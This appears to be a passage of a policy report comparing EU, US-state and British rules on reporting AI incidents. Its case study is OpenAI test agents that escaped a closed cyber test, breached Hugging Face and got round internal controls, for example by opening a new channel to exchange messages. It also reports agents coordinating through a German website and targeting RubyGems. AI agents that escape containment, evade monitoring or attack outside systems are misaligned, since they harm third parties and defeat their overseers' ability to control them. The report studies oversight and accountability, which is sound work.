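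According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got online on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to complete the test, and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found evidence linking the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

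Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks. On 27 June staff traced unusual network activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July. These dates matter because most reporting deadlines depend on when a company discovers an incident.

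### Whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) was in force in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyber security breach, counted from 20 July, gave OpenAI until 25 July.

OpenAI seems to have met that deadline, at least informally. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident within about a day of finding the link.

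The date of the formal report is less clear. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) links his remark to a different incident, in which more than 3,000 agents used a German website for software developers as a noticeboard. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, found that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the German incident, so Regnier was probably referring to the Hugging Face attack.

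The law may not have required OpenAI to report even that. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The answer could differ for the two models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption fits the research model, which OpenAI never meant to sell, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that it had designed a closed test and that the agents' escape did not make it a real-world one.

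The Act also leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on a case in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI may be right that the case was minor, but it was judging its own agents, and the AI Office learned of the case some other way. The Commission has tried to make companies less reluctant to report incidents by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

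### Whether OpenAI had to report it in America

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws give the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury or $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth, for a model that deceives its developer, could apply.

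Arnold and Llerena find each of that category's three conditions open to doubt. On deception, OpenAI's agents certainly got round its controls, but they may have used every available means of solving the task without trying to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests designed to produce the behaviour arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. A materially higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident.

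OpenAI's technical report came out in August, after they wrote, and it slightly strengthens the case for reporting. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents found a new way to exchange messages through an internal service. This is further evidence that the agents were getting round OpenAI's controls, though not that they were deceiving anyone.

If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it. Counted from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. But this category concerns the developer's own controls, so OpenAI may have discovered the incident on 5 July, when staff found the compromised service. The deadline would then have been 20 July, the day before OpenAI told the public.

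No public account appears to mention a report to California's Office of Emergency Services. This proves very little because such reports are confidential.

California has instead acted under older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers the public generally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

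News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. That fits Arnold and Llerena's view that the law does not clearly cover the attack, but Bonta may also have preferred the older laws because they allow more than SB 53's $1 million fine. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

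OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Monitoring rules alone would not require anyone to report such attacks, so California would need to add a reporting duty as well.

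New York's law was not yet in effect. Its deadline would have been 23 July, 72 hours after OpenAI found the link, but the same doubts about the definition would have applied. Illinois had only just passed its law.

### What Britain was entitled to know

OpenAI had no duty as a developer to tell any British authority about the attack, and its Seoul promise to share information "as appropriate" did not create one. Hugging Face, the victim, might have had to notify the Information Commissioner under data protection law if the agents had exposed personal data in a way that put people in Britain at risk, but its report would have been about the data. AISI may have heard from OpenAI privately, since the two work together, but it would have had no grounds to complain if OpenAI had not told it.

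Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it but could not identify the developer until OpenAI came forward. The cyber bill's 24-hour deadline for operators would produce only a report from the victim, so ministers would not have learned from it that OpenAI was involved.

Australia, which also has no frontier AI law, received late notice of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Neither Britain nor Australia can enforce that promise, but both will learn more than they did in 2026 if OpenAI keeps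 it.

### Where the rules agree and differ

All four sets of rules rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. In Britain, the EU, California and New York, the invented company would choose its own risk thresholds and decide whether its model was within them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three campaign groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the most demanding European duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

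KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, asked developers to negotiate a voluntary joint framework for pacing their work. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, which supports the British argument that agreements are quicker than laws. But they stressed that they did not want the framework to replace legislation, and they asked for independent verification, which the Seoul commitments do not require.

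The rules differed most clearly in what officials could do after the attack. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and, according to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. No British authority had a comparable power over OpenAI as a developer. These powers did not produce full answers quickly, though. In November, Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and the Commission asked further questions, including one about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

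The rules also differ on reporting and audits. The EU's reporting rules at least arguably covered the attack, while California's arguably did not. Only Illinois will require the kind of auditor who could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures on 27 June, when staff let the test continue.

Hands-on testing is Britain's main strength, but tests timed to a launch would probably have missed a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The EU Code also ties most of its paperwork to a launch. California's quarterly summaries come closest to covering a model like this.

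### Whether foreign laws protect Britain anyway

Britain gets some benefit from other countries' laws without having to pass its own, which is one argument for leaving things as they are. AISI, journalists and British businesses can read the documents that California makes companies publish, and these usually describe the same models that people in Britain use. If Bonta persuades a judge to order safer testing at OpenAI, British networks will be safer too, because an agent that escapes in San Francisco can reach British servers as easily as American ones.

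That benefit comes from rules about how companies train and test models, while rules about what they may sell mainly protect the market they cover. A company that had to repair its model for the EU might well repair it everywhere, since keeping two versions costs money. But it could also leave the British version unchanged, and no British authority could object.

The most useful information is in the EU's model reports and the US states' internal-use summaries, and it is confidential. Foreign officials also ask about their own concerns. In November, for example, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected, but no British authority could require them to answer the same question about Britain.

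Employees may also send tips abroad. The AI Office has an anonymous inbox for people with a professional connection to a model provider, who could include an engineer in London. The Commission might therefore learn about a danger in London before British ministers do.

British authorities cannot enforce any of these laws. If AISI tested the invented company's model and found that the Californian transparency report had badly misrepresented the model's abilities, it could publish its results or send them to California. The state would then decide whether to act.

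Information-sharing agreements could improve this. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that have confidentiality arrangements with them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this route, and Britain could seek to use it for incident reports. However, the provision refers to "regulatory authorities", and ministers have maintained since 2023 that AISI is not a regulator. The government might have to choose another body to receive the reports, or give AISI a new legal status.

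American states would find it harder to share information. Some state laws limit the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits and consider the assessments especially relevant to national security. California cannot send its incident reports directly to a foreign government. AISI might receive them through its American counterpart, but Britain would probably have to negotiate this separately from the two bodies' agreement on testing. The federal government could also refuse or delay, as it reportedly sought to do with new models in September.

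Britain could offer AISI's test results in exchange for incident reports. American policymakers might accept, since Arnold and Llerena describe AISI as a potential source of trusted expertise for them, and so might the Commission, which is still building its own capacity to test models. British officials would then know what a company had told a foreign authority, but they would have to send any follow-up questions through that authority.
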